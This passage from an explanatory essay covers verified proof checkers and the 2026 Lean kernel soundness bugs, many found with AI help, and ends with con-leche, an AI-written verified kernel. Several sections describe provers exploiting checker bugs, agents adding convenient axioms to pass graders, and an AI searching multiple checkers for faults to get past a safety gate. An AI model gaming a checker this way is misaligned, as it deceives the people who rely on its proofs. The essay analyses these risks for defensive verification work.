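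Candle's theorem needs no assumption about infinite sets because it covers only what HOL can derive. A user who wants to conclude that a theorem is true must also trust HOL. Abrahamsson also verified a simpler program that checks files of finished proofs. That proof covers the program's machine code and shows that the theorems it accepts are true in every model. The checker processed a file of 2.1 million proof commands in about 12 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the fastest unverified version.

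The trusted base now contains HOL4, which is unverified. Kumar and colleagues answer that other checkers can check the exported proofs, so nobody has to trust HOL4 in particular. They also suggest running the correctness proof through the verified checker itself. Passing this test would be evidence that the checker is correct, but not proof, because, as they point out, a broken checker might have a flaw that makes it accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

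### Milawa: replacing the checker without adding strength

Candle is a single checker that was verified from outside. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, in which a checker verifies its own replacement. Milawa's logic is about recursive Lisp functions and is much simpler than HOL. Milawa starts with a checker that accepts only proofs written out in very small steps. This checker checks a proof that a more capable checker is acceptable, and the more capable one then takes over and checks the proof for the next.

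*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the levels, numbered up to 11. Level 2 accepts whole steps of propositional reasoning, level 3 adds facts about basic functions, level 10 can rewrite expressions under conditions, and level 11 accepts the high-level tactics that people use. The proofs for the full sequence contain about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

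Löb's theorem seems to forbid this. Call the old checker A and the new one B, and write □ₐP for "A accepts some proof of P" and □ᵦP for the same about B. Suppose A had to prove that B is sound, meaning that □ᵦP → P for every P. A can prove that B accepts everything A accepts, so A would also prove □ₐP → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, A would then prove every P, including 0 = 1.

Milawa requires A to prove only this:

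□ᵦP → □ₐP, for every P.

Both sides of the statement are about whether proofs exist, not whether P is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If B were a copy of A, the statement would be trivial. For a more capable B, A can prove it by showing how to expand each of B's larger steps into a series of A's small ones. For example, if B accepts "C, therefore B₁ or C" as a single step and A needs six, the proof has to show that those six steps work for any formulas B₁ and C.

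Someone who trusts A can now trust B. A has proved that whatever B accepts has a proof in A, and since A is sound, this claim is true. So if B accepts P, P has a proof in A, and since A is sound, P is true. The argument relies on A's soundness twice but never requires A to prove its own soundness.

The new checkers' proofs can be far shorter, which makes a great difference in practice, but the checkers add no logical strength. According to Milawa's project page, even the level 11 checker accepts only formulas that the first checker also accepts.

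The argument also fails if A is consistent but not sound, as PA* is. PA* proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that every statement has a proof in PA*. So if A is PA*, it proves □ᵦP → □ₐP for *any* new checker B, and a consistent checker could be replaced by one that accepts everything.

A designer could prevent this by asking for more than the existence of a proof in A. The designer could require B's supporters to supply a program that translates every proof in B into a proof in A within a fixed and easily computed number of steps. They would then have to prove that the translation never fails, and A's consistency is enough for a claim of that form.

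None of this shows that the first checker deserves trust. To show that, Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its kernel implement the logic, and that their Lisp system, Jitawa, runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and 200 lines of unverified C. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never proves a statement that is false under the intended meaning of its logic, no matter how a user replaces the checker. This is a stronger kind of conclusion than Candle's, which is about derivability. HOL4 can prove it without assuming anything about infinite sets because, as Kumar and colleagues note, Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL.

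### Rocq and the assumption of normalisation

Rocq, until recently called Coq, has a richer logic than HOL and a more complicated kernel. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in that kernel. It presents a new checker for most of Rocq's logic, verified in Rocq.

In Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has that type. The checker often has to determine whether two types are the same, which it does by computing both as far as possible. Normalisation is the property that such computations always finish. Without it, the checker might run forever. Rocq accepts only functions that provably finish, so without normalisation Sozeau and colleagues could not have defined their checker in the usual way.

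Normalisation also implies consistency. If falsehood had a proof, one could simplify that proof until no further step was possible, but the rules allow no fully simplified proof of falsehood. So by Gödel's theorem, Rocq cannot prove normalisation for its own logic unless that logic is inconsistent. Sozeau and colleagues took normalisation as an axiom and proved that their checker accepts only proofs that obey Rocq's typing rules.

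The 2020 version also assumed some other properties of the logic. A later version, *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), proved them and showed that the checker accepts every proof that obeys the rules. In the process, the team found that Rocq's official checker was rejecting some correct proofs, and its developers fixed this. The guarantee initially covered less of the translation to runnable code than Candle's did. Abrahamsson points out that the verified translation of the 2020 checker ended at an idealised language, not at OCaml, which people would use to run it.

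The table compares the results. Each of them also depends on the host system in which its authors carried out the proof.

| System | Result | Host system | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light without infinity (Harrison) | The logic is consistent | HOL Light | None |
| HOL Light without definitions (Harrison) | The logic is consistent | HOL Light | Axiom I: a large enough set exists |
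| HOL with definitions (Kumar and colleagues) | The logic is consistent | HOL4 | A set theory with an infinite set has a model |
| Candle | The machine code outputs only theorems that HOL can derive | HOL4 | The processor matches its model |
| Milawa, later levels | Each new checker accepts only what the first could prove | Milawa | None |
| Milawa, kernel | The machine code proves only true statements | HOL4 | The processor matches its model, and the C code works |
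| Rocq | The checker accepts exactly the proofs that obey the rules | Rocq | Normalisation |

### What an extra axiom buys

None of these assumptions would persuade someone who already doubted the logic. Axiom I implies that HOL is consistent, so anyone who thinks HOL might be inconsistent has at least as much reason to doubt axiom I. The same applies to Rocq and normalisation. The proof is still valuable to a user who accepts the logic, because it replaces trust in a program with trust in a mathematical statement. People have examined statements about infinite sets for over a century, while a kernel newly written by an AI has had no comparable scrutiny.

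An extra axiom can also give a system a form of self-trust. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, built a reflection principle for HOL inside HOL. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. They used this assumption to construct a model of HOL whose objects correspond to the ordinary objects of HOL outside the model. If HOL proves P, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies that P is true in the model, and the correspondence then implies that P is true outside it. The system can therefore infer P from "HOL proves P", which is a stronger result than Milawa's replacement step gives.

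By Löb's theorem, the system with the large cardinal cannot do this for all of *its own* proofs. It relates to HOL as T₁, with its reflection axioms for T, relates to T. An AI that used this method to approve its successors would need to either start with a supply of such axioms or accept a successor with weaker ones.

### Willard's self-verifying arithmetics

Some weak systems prove their own consistency. Dan Willard constructed a family of them in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001). They have subtraction and division as basic operations instead of addition and multiplication. They can still express "x times y is z" as a statement about division, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

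This matters because Gödel's argument needs numbers large enough to code proofs about proofs. Squaring a number roughly doubles its number of digits, so repeated squaring soon yields enormous numbers, while adding a number to itself adds only one binary digit. If a system cannot prove that products always exist, it cannot prove that the numbers needed for the argument exist.

Each of Willard's systems has an axiom asserting its own consistency, meaning that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to Peano Arithmetic would make it inconsistent. Willard used ordinary mathematics to show that his weaker systems remain consistent.

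Willard's systems cannot prove that products always exist, so they cannot prove that every rectangle with whole-number sides has an area, a weakness that would soon matter in engineering. A system that proves that sums always exist can prove its own consistency only for restricted forms of proof, which roughly speaking do without lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, the system has to give up the claim that sums always exist, too. Willard also proved that there is little room for improvement. His systems do not prove the full reflection principle, so they could not justify acting on everything they prove.

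It is also unclear what the self-proof adds, because an inconsistent system proves its own consistency too. The reason to believe that Willard's systems are consistent is Willard's proof, which uses mathematics the systems lack. Anyone who accepts this mathematics could just as well use a stronger checker.

### Artemov's consistency scheme

In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Sergei Artemov made the bolder claim that Peano Arithmetic can prove its own consistency if consistency is stated in the right way. Gödel's theorem is about the single formula Con(PA), which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov prefers a scheme with a separate statement, "D is not a proof of 0 = 1", for each derivation D. He considers this closer to what David Hilbert wanted when he asked for consistency proofs in the 1920s. The single formula also covers the extra "numbers" in some models of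 arithmetic, which do not code real derivations.

To prove the scheme, Artemov gives a procedure that takes any derivation D and produces a proof in Peano Arithmetic that D does not end in 0 = 1. D contains finitely many formulas, so their complexity is bounded. Peano Arithmetic cannot define truth for its whole language, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given complexity. It can therefore prove that each line of D is true in this limited sense and that 0 = 1 is not. Peano Arithmetic also proves that the procedure works for every D.

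The mathematics is correct, and logicians had known the main ingredients for decades. The dispute is over whether it amounts to a proof of consistency. The main objection is that Peano Arithmetic has proved "for every D, there is a proof that D is harmless", and getting from there to "every D is harmless" requires the reflection principle, the assumption that what Peano Arithmetic proves is true.

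The difference matters for a safety claim. The earlier program prints 1 if it finds a contradiction in T. T proves that, for every n, there is a proof in T that the program has not printed 1 by step n. But if T is consistent, it does not prove that the program *never* prints 1, which is the claim an operator wants before leaving the program running. Artemov's complaint about non-standard numbers would apply equally to every other claim that something never happens, and nobody proposes to weaken all of those.

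Artemov's method also fails to distinguish consistent systems from inconsistent ones. If we add a contradiction to the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, the larger system can still carry out his procedure, because it proves that each of its own axioms is true in the limited sense. It would certify every derivation as harmless, including those that end in 0 = 1. Artemov may still be right about how to read Hilbert, but a safety engineer can't use his method to find out whether a checker's logic is consistent.

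## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: Lean's kernel fails in 2026

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, as Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel had no correctness proof like Candle's. Users relied on the kernel's good record and on independent checkers that could check the same proofs. That July, the kernel and the main independent checker both accepted an invalid proof.

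The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence continues 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, whose earlier work on HOL underlies Candle, published a false disproof in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

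On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Leonardo de Moura writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. De Moura created Lean and co-founded the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it.

### What the two checkers missed

Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree might be a node together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees appear inside a list, and the kernel handles it by constructing an auxiliary type. The construction dropped certain arguments before the kernel had checked them, so an ill-formed expression could go unchecked. Nanoda did check those arguments, but the copy that passed the file was a week old and had an unrelated bug, a missing check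 on the name of a type. The file used an expression that the kernel never checked and the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, suggested that the two bugs surfaced so close together because models had become strong enough to find them. A third bug fits his explanation. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that on 22 July the developers fixed another kernel fault that allowed a proof of False. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

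Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the Collatz bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, would have caught the bad expression. But Lean also lets users write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura disagreed, arguing that the front end is untrusted by design and that an attacker could bypass it anyway by writing the compiled proof file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own. Necula's proof-carrying code also treats the producer as untrusted.

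### A fault in the program or in the theory

De Moura calls the Collatz bug an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory, which is the set of rules as a logician would write them on paper. If those rules allowed a proof of False, every correct checker would accept it, so re-checking would not help. The developers would have to change the rules, and some legitimate theorems might lose their proofs. In the Collatz case, the rules forbade the step, but the program failed to enforce them. A correct checker rejects the file, and adding the missing check leaves valid proofs valid.

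There is good evidence that the theory is sound. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated a close relative of Lean's theory into standard set theory with added large cardinals. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's own theory is consistent. Both results assume that the set theory is itself consistent. Carneiro has also been building lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, and a proof that it implements the theory. In July 2026 that proof did not yet cover types like those in the Collatz file, and lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the kernel's code. De Moura says that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

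The fault was in the program, not in the consistency of Lean's rules, so Gödel's second theorem had nothing to do with this failure.

### The bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to help the Lean developers search the kernel for more programming mistakes. By 1 August they had fixed six, all of which nanoda caught. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three of these as soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one. The other two posed no known threat to soundness.

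Only one of the six could defeat comparator, the tool the Lean FRO recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Comparator checks an exported copy of the proof, separately from the program that produced it. The other soundness faults required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

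The search continued through August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on the 24th. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) he cites both postmortems as evidence that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam reported using OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it saved time by combining earlier answers. Its answer could therefore depend on which questions had come before. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this fault, and nanoda caught both.
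- The kernel sometimes treated an expression as ordinary data when it should have rejected it because it could not tell what kind of thing it was. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have the fault.
- The third fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. A counter could overflow and corrupt memory, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory an attacker could turn this into a proof of False. Kernels that do not use the Lean runtime were unaffected.

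A different runtime bug attracted attention in September because it produced a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a logical definition for extracting part of a string, and separate compiled code that does this faster. For extremely large positions, the definition gave an empty string but the compiled code gave the whole string, which is a contradiction.

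Ilunga stresses that this was not a kernel soundness bug. The proof used an optional feature that accepts the compiled program's answer as an axiom, and the kernel correctly derived a false conclusion from that false axiom. Lean listed the axiom among those behind the theorem, so a user who read the list would have had a warning, whereas the Collatz bug gave none.

Gopinathan had already found a memory error in Lean's runtime that spring, while testing a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he describes how Claude ran more than 105 million tests on the program. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed the one in the runtime and a crash in a part of the program that nobody had verified. The proofs held for everything they covered, but they did not cover the runtime,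 which was part of the trusted base.

### Stored proofs or a smaller kernel

Two days after the Collatz fix, Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's design was partly to blame. His dispute with de Moura is over two designs that are each about half a century old.

Lean follows the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created the early proof language Automath. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Anyone who distrusts one checker can use another or write a new one. Paulson links to de Moura's March 2026 post *Who Watches the Provers?*, which argues that a stored proof is a certificate open to independent checking. In a June presentation, Lean FRO (2026) added that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither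 would catch alone.

The other design is called LCF, after a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. In an LCF system, a theorem is a kind of data that only the kernel can create. The kernel has a function for each rule of inference. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". Milner designed the programming language ML so that no other code could produce a theorem. A complicated or buggy proof-search program may therefore fail to return a theorem, but it cannot bypass the kernel's rules. The system can discard each step once the kernel has carried it out, so it does not need to store proofs. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light all work this way.

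Paulson objects to the resources needed to store proofs. He compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote that he was "not aware of a single instance" of an independent checker detecting a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's October post supports the complaint about resources. One Lean repository now has more than 50 million lines, people are proposing libraries of over a billion, and de Moura concedes that the current method of external checking does not scale to that size.

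For AI-written proofs, though, the drawback is hard to avoid, because a proof-carrying output has to include a proof. An LCF system could instead send the program that builds the theorem, but the recipient would then have to run the AI's code alongside the kernel and either trust the programming language to keep the two separate or rely on a proof of their separation like Candle's. The recipient can check a stored proof without running any of the AI's code.

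Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory or HOL, a few basic principles are enough to construct recursive functions and types such as lists and trees. The construction is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such types, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those rules.

The history of Lean gives this argument some support. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, and Lean 4 moved that translation into it. But nobody had used the AI models of 2026 to look for bugs in Lean 3, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems.

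Breitner has since built a tool that does roughly what Paulson recommends. It constructs Lean's types from five basic ones and proves that the constructions obey the expected rules. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits of the equality fault. But a smaller logic would not have prevented the runtime's counter from overflowing, and the small HOL kernels had their own soundness bugs in the renaming of variables.

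### Paulson's claim against the record

Paulson made his claim about independent checkers on 30 July, before most of the results were public. The table lists the July and August soundness faults for which de Moura or the Lean FRO gave enough information to tell how nanoda performed.

| Fault in Lean | Nanoda |
|---|---|
| Nested types (the Collatz bug) | The old version accepted the file through a bug of its own; the current version does not have that bug |
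| Module system | Caught it |
| Recognising which types are statements | Caught it |
| Names that clash with the kernel's internal names | Caught it |
| Remembered answers about equality | Caught both exploits |
| Expressions of undetermined kind | Accepted the false proof |
| Counter in the runtime | Unaffected, since nanoda does not use the Lean runtime |

Nanoda rejects proofs that exploit five of the seven faults, or six in its current version, so independent checkers can be useful. Paulson's claim is narrower than saying they are useless, and it may still be true. In these cases people or AI agents were looking for a fault in the kernel, and nanoda's verdict then showed that it would have stopped the proof. There is no report of nanoda rejecting a false theorem that people were already relying on.

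That matters for ordinary mathematics, where errors are accidental and apparently very rare. But an AI that submits a proof to a safety gate may have searched for a fault, so the gate needs at least one checker that rejects a proof that exploits one.

### What a second checker buys

Suppose that a faulty proof, produced by accident, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past either of two checkers. If their faults are independent, the chance that it gets past both is 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose instead that a proof which fools the first checker has a chance s of having used a fault that the second checker shares. With p for the 1 in 1,000, the chance of fooling both becomes

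p × (s + (1 − s) × p).

One of the seven faults in the table was shared. If s is 1/7, the result is about 1 in 7,000, so the second checker reduces the risk by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000. The true factor could be quite different, because the seven faults came from a deliberate search and are not a fair sample. But even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of independence.

An AI that searches for faults undermines the estimate further. It can try millions of candidates on its own copies of both checkers and submit only one that passes, so the risk depends on whether each checker has a bug the AI can find, rather than on the chance that a random faulty proof gets through. If each checker independently has a 1/2 chance of containing such a bug, the chance that both do is 1/4. The second checker therefore only halves the risk, provided that the AI can use both bugs in the same proof.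 It also doesn't make the attack much harder, because the work of finding the two bugs adds rather than multiplies. If each bug takes a week to find, finding both takes two weeks.

An attacker can't always combine bugs in two checkers, because each checker has to accept the whole file, including the part that exploits the other. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with others because it left a spot that the kernel did not examine. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an attacker could use that spot to exploit unrelated bugs in an external checker, as Kumar's file did.

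The chances are not really independent either. The same model can search both checkers for bugs, and a public bug report about one suggests what to try on the other. Programmers also copy each other's designs, which is how lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, had 36 by December 2026, but a checker ported from another adds less protection than one written from scratch.

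Defenders can search for bugs with the same models, and each bug they fix makes the attacker's job harder. The Arena runs every checker on a collection of valid and invalid proofs, and ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. It now includes tests based on the Collatz exploit. But fixes help only those who install them, and in July a week-old copy of nanoda was already out of date.

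Since October, a single Lean command can re-check a project with four additional kernels, including the verified Con-leche, and with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. De Moura argues that kernels built with different compilers and runtimes are very unlikely to share a compiler or runtime bug. The counter fault supports his argument, because it affected only kernels that used Lean's runtime. If all the kernels must agree, a bug in any one of them may block a valid proof, but for a safety gate that is better than accepting an invalid one.

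### Exploits that nobody asked for

Most of the known attacks on Lean came from people who were looking for bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. The nearest thing to a counterexample came in 2025, when a theorem prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek "tricked" Lean in a subtle way, as Rute (2025) recalled on a Lean forum. Rute worried that provers trained by reinforcement learning could find such tricks and learn to repeat them. They could do this without intending to deceive, because training that rewards any proof Lean accepts also rewards the false ones.

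Breitner's observation is also less reassuring than it seems, because an agent can usually cheat in easier ways than by exploiting a kernel bug. In the *Vero* test, Ye and colleagues had to guard against agents that added a convenient axiom. As graders block the easy methods, bugs in the checker will become relatively more attractive. Agents already have the skill to exploit them, as OpenAI's agent showed when it turned one kernel fault into two working exploits.

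## Con-leche: a proof checker written and verified by AI

Lean now has a checker that, like Candle and Milawa, comes with a proof of its own correctness. In October 2026 de Moura announced that Lean ships with con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude models wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. This is close to what critics of provable safety have in mind, since AI wrote both the component that checks AI's work and the argument for trusting that component. In November people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

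### From a verifying checker to a verified one

On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner asked Claude for a program that would justify each step it took, which he calls a "verifying" checker. This was a more modest goal than verifying a checker, which he did not set out to do because the theory behind Carneiro's lean4lean was still unfinished.

Con-leche began as a copy of nanoda with a small proof system for set theory inside. Every Lean expression e had a meaning as a set, written [e]. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it had to prove [e] = [e′] in the small system. Whenever it concluded that e had type t, it had to prove [e] ∈ [t]. A user would need to trust only the small system, even if the rest of the checker was full of bugs.

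After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it was too slow for practical use. One reason was that it had to carry all the set-theoretic proofs around. The other was that it had to work out the types again before each substitution of an argument into a function's definition, a step checkers often use to apply functions. The substitution is valid only if the argument lies in the function's domain. Lean's typing rules normally guarantee this, but it does not follow from the fact that the whole expression is a member of some set. Breitner calls such extra work the "certification tax".

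A verified checker avoids this overhead because someone proves in advance that every step it can take is valid. Breitner abandoned the verifying checker but considers it a crucial step towards con-leche because it led to his tool for constructing Lean's types from five basic ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

As Lean checks a file, it builds an environment containing every definition, type, axiom and theorem it has accepted so far. Con-leche's theorem is that every environment the checker accepts has a model in set theory. The model follows the one Carneiro constructed in 2019, which *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) summarises.

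Lean sorts its types into levels called universes. The bottom universe contains statements, the next contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, and each universe is a member of the one above. Carneiro's model turns all of these into sets:

- A false statement becomes the empty set. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and every proof of the statement becomes that member.
- An ordinary type becomes the set of its members.
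- Each universe above the bottom one becomes a set large enough to contain all the types in that universe.

Under Lean's rules, if e has type t, then [e] ∈ [t], and if e and e′ count as equal by computation, then [e] = [e′]. If an accepted environment contained a proof p of False, then [p] would be a member of [False]. But [False] is the empty set, so p cannot exist.

To cover con-leche as well as Lean's rules, the proof has to show that the program respects these facts and that each declaration it accepts extends the model. The proof would fail for a checker with the Collatz bug, because that checker would accept an argument without checking its type, so nothing would guarantee that the argument's set was a member of the right set.

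The theorem covers only what con-leche accepts. A checker that rejected every file would also satisfy it, so the evidence that con-leche is useful has to come from tests. In a late November round of the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche rejected 94 of 97 invalid proofs, accepted 144 of 150 valid ones, and declined to judge the other nine.

### The assumption about set theory

Con-leche handles nearly all of Lean's logic. If Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, Lean would in effect prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent. So con-leche's theorem needs an assumption that Lean cannot prove, which de Moura gives as the consistency of the set theory used in the model.

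The universes determine how strong that set theory must be. If a universe contains a type t, it also contains the type of functions from t to statements, which corresponds to the set of all subsets of [t]. The set for the universe must have room for the results of this step, however often Lean repeats it, and for the types Lean forms in other ways. Carneiro's model gets such sets from inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable size κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and the union of fewer than κ such sets is also smaller than κ. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, then ZFC has a model and is consistent. ZFC therefore cannot prove that one exists.

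A proof that uses more universes needs more inaccessible cardinals. Let ZFC⁺ be ZFC with an extra axiom for each number n, asserting that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro's model shows that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC⁺ is. Werner had shown in 1997 how to build set theory inside this kind of logic, which gives the converse. So Lean's logic and ZFC⁺ are either both consistent or both inconsistent. (Bresolin and Mamino describe the extra axioms as "there are infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, but each proof they consider uses only finitely many. As a single axiom, "infinitely many" would be stronger, and would let set theory prove that Lean is consistent.)

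For any particular n, Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. It can therefore prove, with no extra assumption, that the part of its own logic limited to a given number of universes is consistent, though the proof needs more universes than that part contains. By Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot prove the general statement that this holds for every number of universes, because that would prove its own consistency. Artemov's scheme has the same gap. Con-leche accepts files with any number of universes, so its theorem needs the general statement, and the consistency of ZFC⁺ is about the least one could assume.

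Giving up the axiom of choice weakens Lean's logic less than logicians had expected. Carneiro (2026) proved in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that Lean's type theory, with only the law of excluded middle and two universes above the statements, can prove that ZF, set theory without choice, is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the consistency of even this small part of Lean, and users who gave up choice would still need an assumption that goes beyond ZF.

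A consistent system can still prove falsehoods, as PA* does, so Bresolin and Mamino go beyond consistency and show that Lean and ZFC⁺ prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If Lean proves it, ZFC⁺ does too, so a mathematician who believes what ZFC⁺ proves should believe the conjecture. Knowing only that Lean is consistent would not be enough, because no finite computation could refute the conjecture if it were false.

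### The chain of trust

A user who relies on con-leche depends on a chain of people, programs and assumptions.

| Link | Error that could survive | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency proof, by Claude | None, if the kernel works: it rejects an invalid proof | None needed |
| Wording of the theorem | The theorem may promise less than users think | People read the definitions |
| Official Lean kernel | It may have accepted an invalid consistency proof | Other kernels check the same proof |
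| Lean's logic and the set theory behind it | They may be inconsistent | Mathematicians' experience with them |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | The running program may differ from the one in the proof | Con-ron |
| Hardware | The processor may make errors | Runs on different machines |

Con-leche protects users from bugs in the official kernel, but that kernel also checked the proof that con-leche works, so the chain of trust is circular.

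The loop does not make the proof worthless, because a kernel bug does no harm by itself. For the loop to let a false theorem through con-leche, three things have to go wrong together:

1. The official kernel has a bug that allows invalid proofs.
2. Con-leche's consistency proof makes use of that bug.
3. Con-leche has a bug of its own that accepts the false theorem.

An accidental mistake is unlikely to meet the second condition, as Harrison argued for HOL Light. That argument is weaker when an AI writes the proof, because the AI might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to prove a hard theorem. Re-checking the proof with other kernels reduces this risk. The Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a large valid file named con-leche, apparently an export of the project itself. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Two reject it, but they also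 reject Lean's own core library, so the problem is probably in those checkers. Con-leche also accepts the file, but a broken checker might accept it too.

More checkers don't help if Lean's logic itself is flawed. In their joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities credited con-leche's proof with "addressing concerns that Lean's logic itself might have flaws". This is only partly right, because an inconsistent logic would also prove that con-leche is consistent. The proof is still some evidence about the logic, because someone who tries to justify a bad rule in terms of sets will normally get stuck. Werner and Carneiro provide better evidence, because their arguments are ordinary mathematics that people can assess without trusting Lean.

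Bresolin and Mamino suggest breaking the loop by formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. This would give a Lean kernel verified outside Lean. In principle, it would also allow many Lean proofs to be translated automatically into set theory, where independent programs could check them. Bresolin and Mamino do not expect this to be easy.

### Trusting the compiler

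Unlike Candle's theorem, which is about machine code, con-leche's is about a program in Lean. Lean's compiler must still translate that program, and Lean's runtime must handle its memory and its arithmetic on very large numbers. A fault in either could make the running checker accept something that the verified algorithm rejects. The summer's counter overflow showed that such faults exist.

Someone could also plant a fault on purpose, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The attacker also makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the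 compiled compiler still contains both changes and will add them to every new compiler it produces from the clean source. Verifying the source therefore doesn't protect against the attack. Lean's compiler is largely written in Lean, so the same attack is possible in principle, with con-leche in place of the password program.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling and set it out in full in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose we have a suspect compiler A, its source code S, and an unrelated compiler T.

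1. Compile S with T. The result, X, is a compiler that behaves as S specifies, although its machine code looks different from A's.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S and compiled itself from S, then Y and A should be identical. A self-copying back door in A would show up as a difference, unless T contains a matching one. The method also requires that compiling the same source in the same way always gives the same output.

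Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool that turns Rust programs into Lean functions, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm, which means roughly that it accepts only what the algorithm would accept. The consistency theorem therefore applies to con-ron too. Because con-ron goes through the Rust compiler and does not use Lean's runtime, a user who requires both checkers to accept a proof is well protected against compiler and runtime faults.

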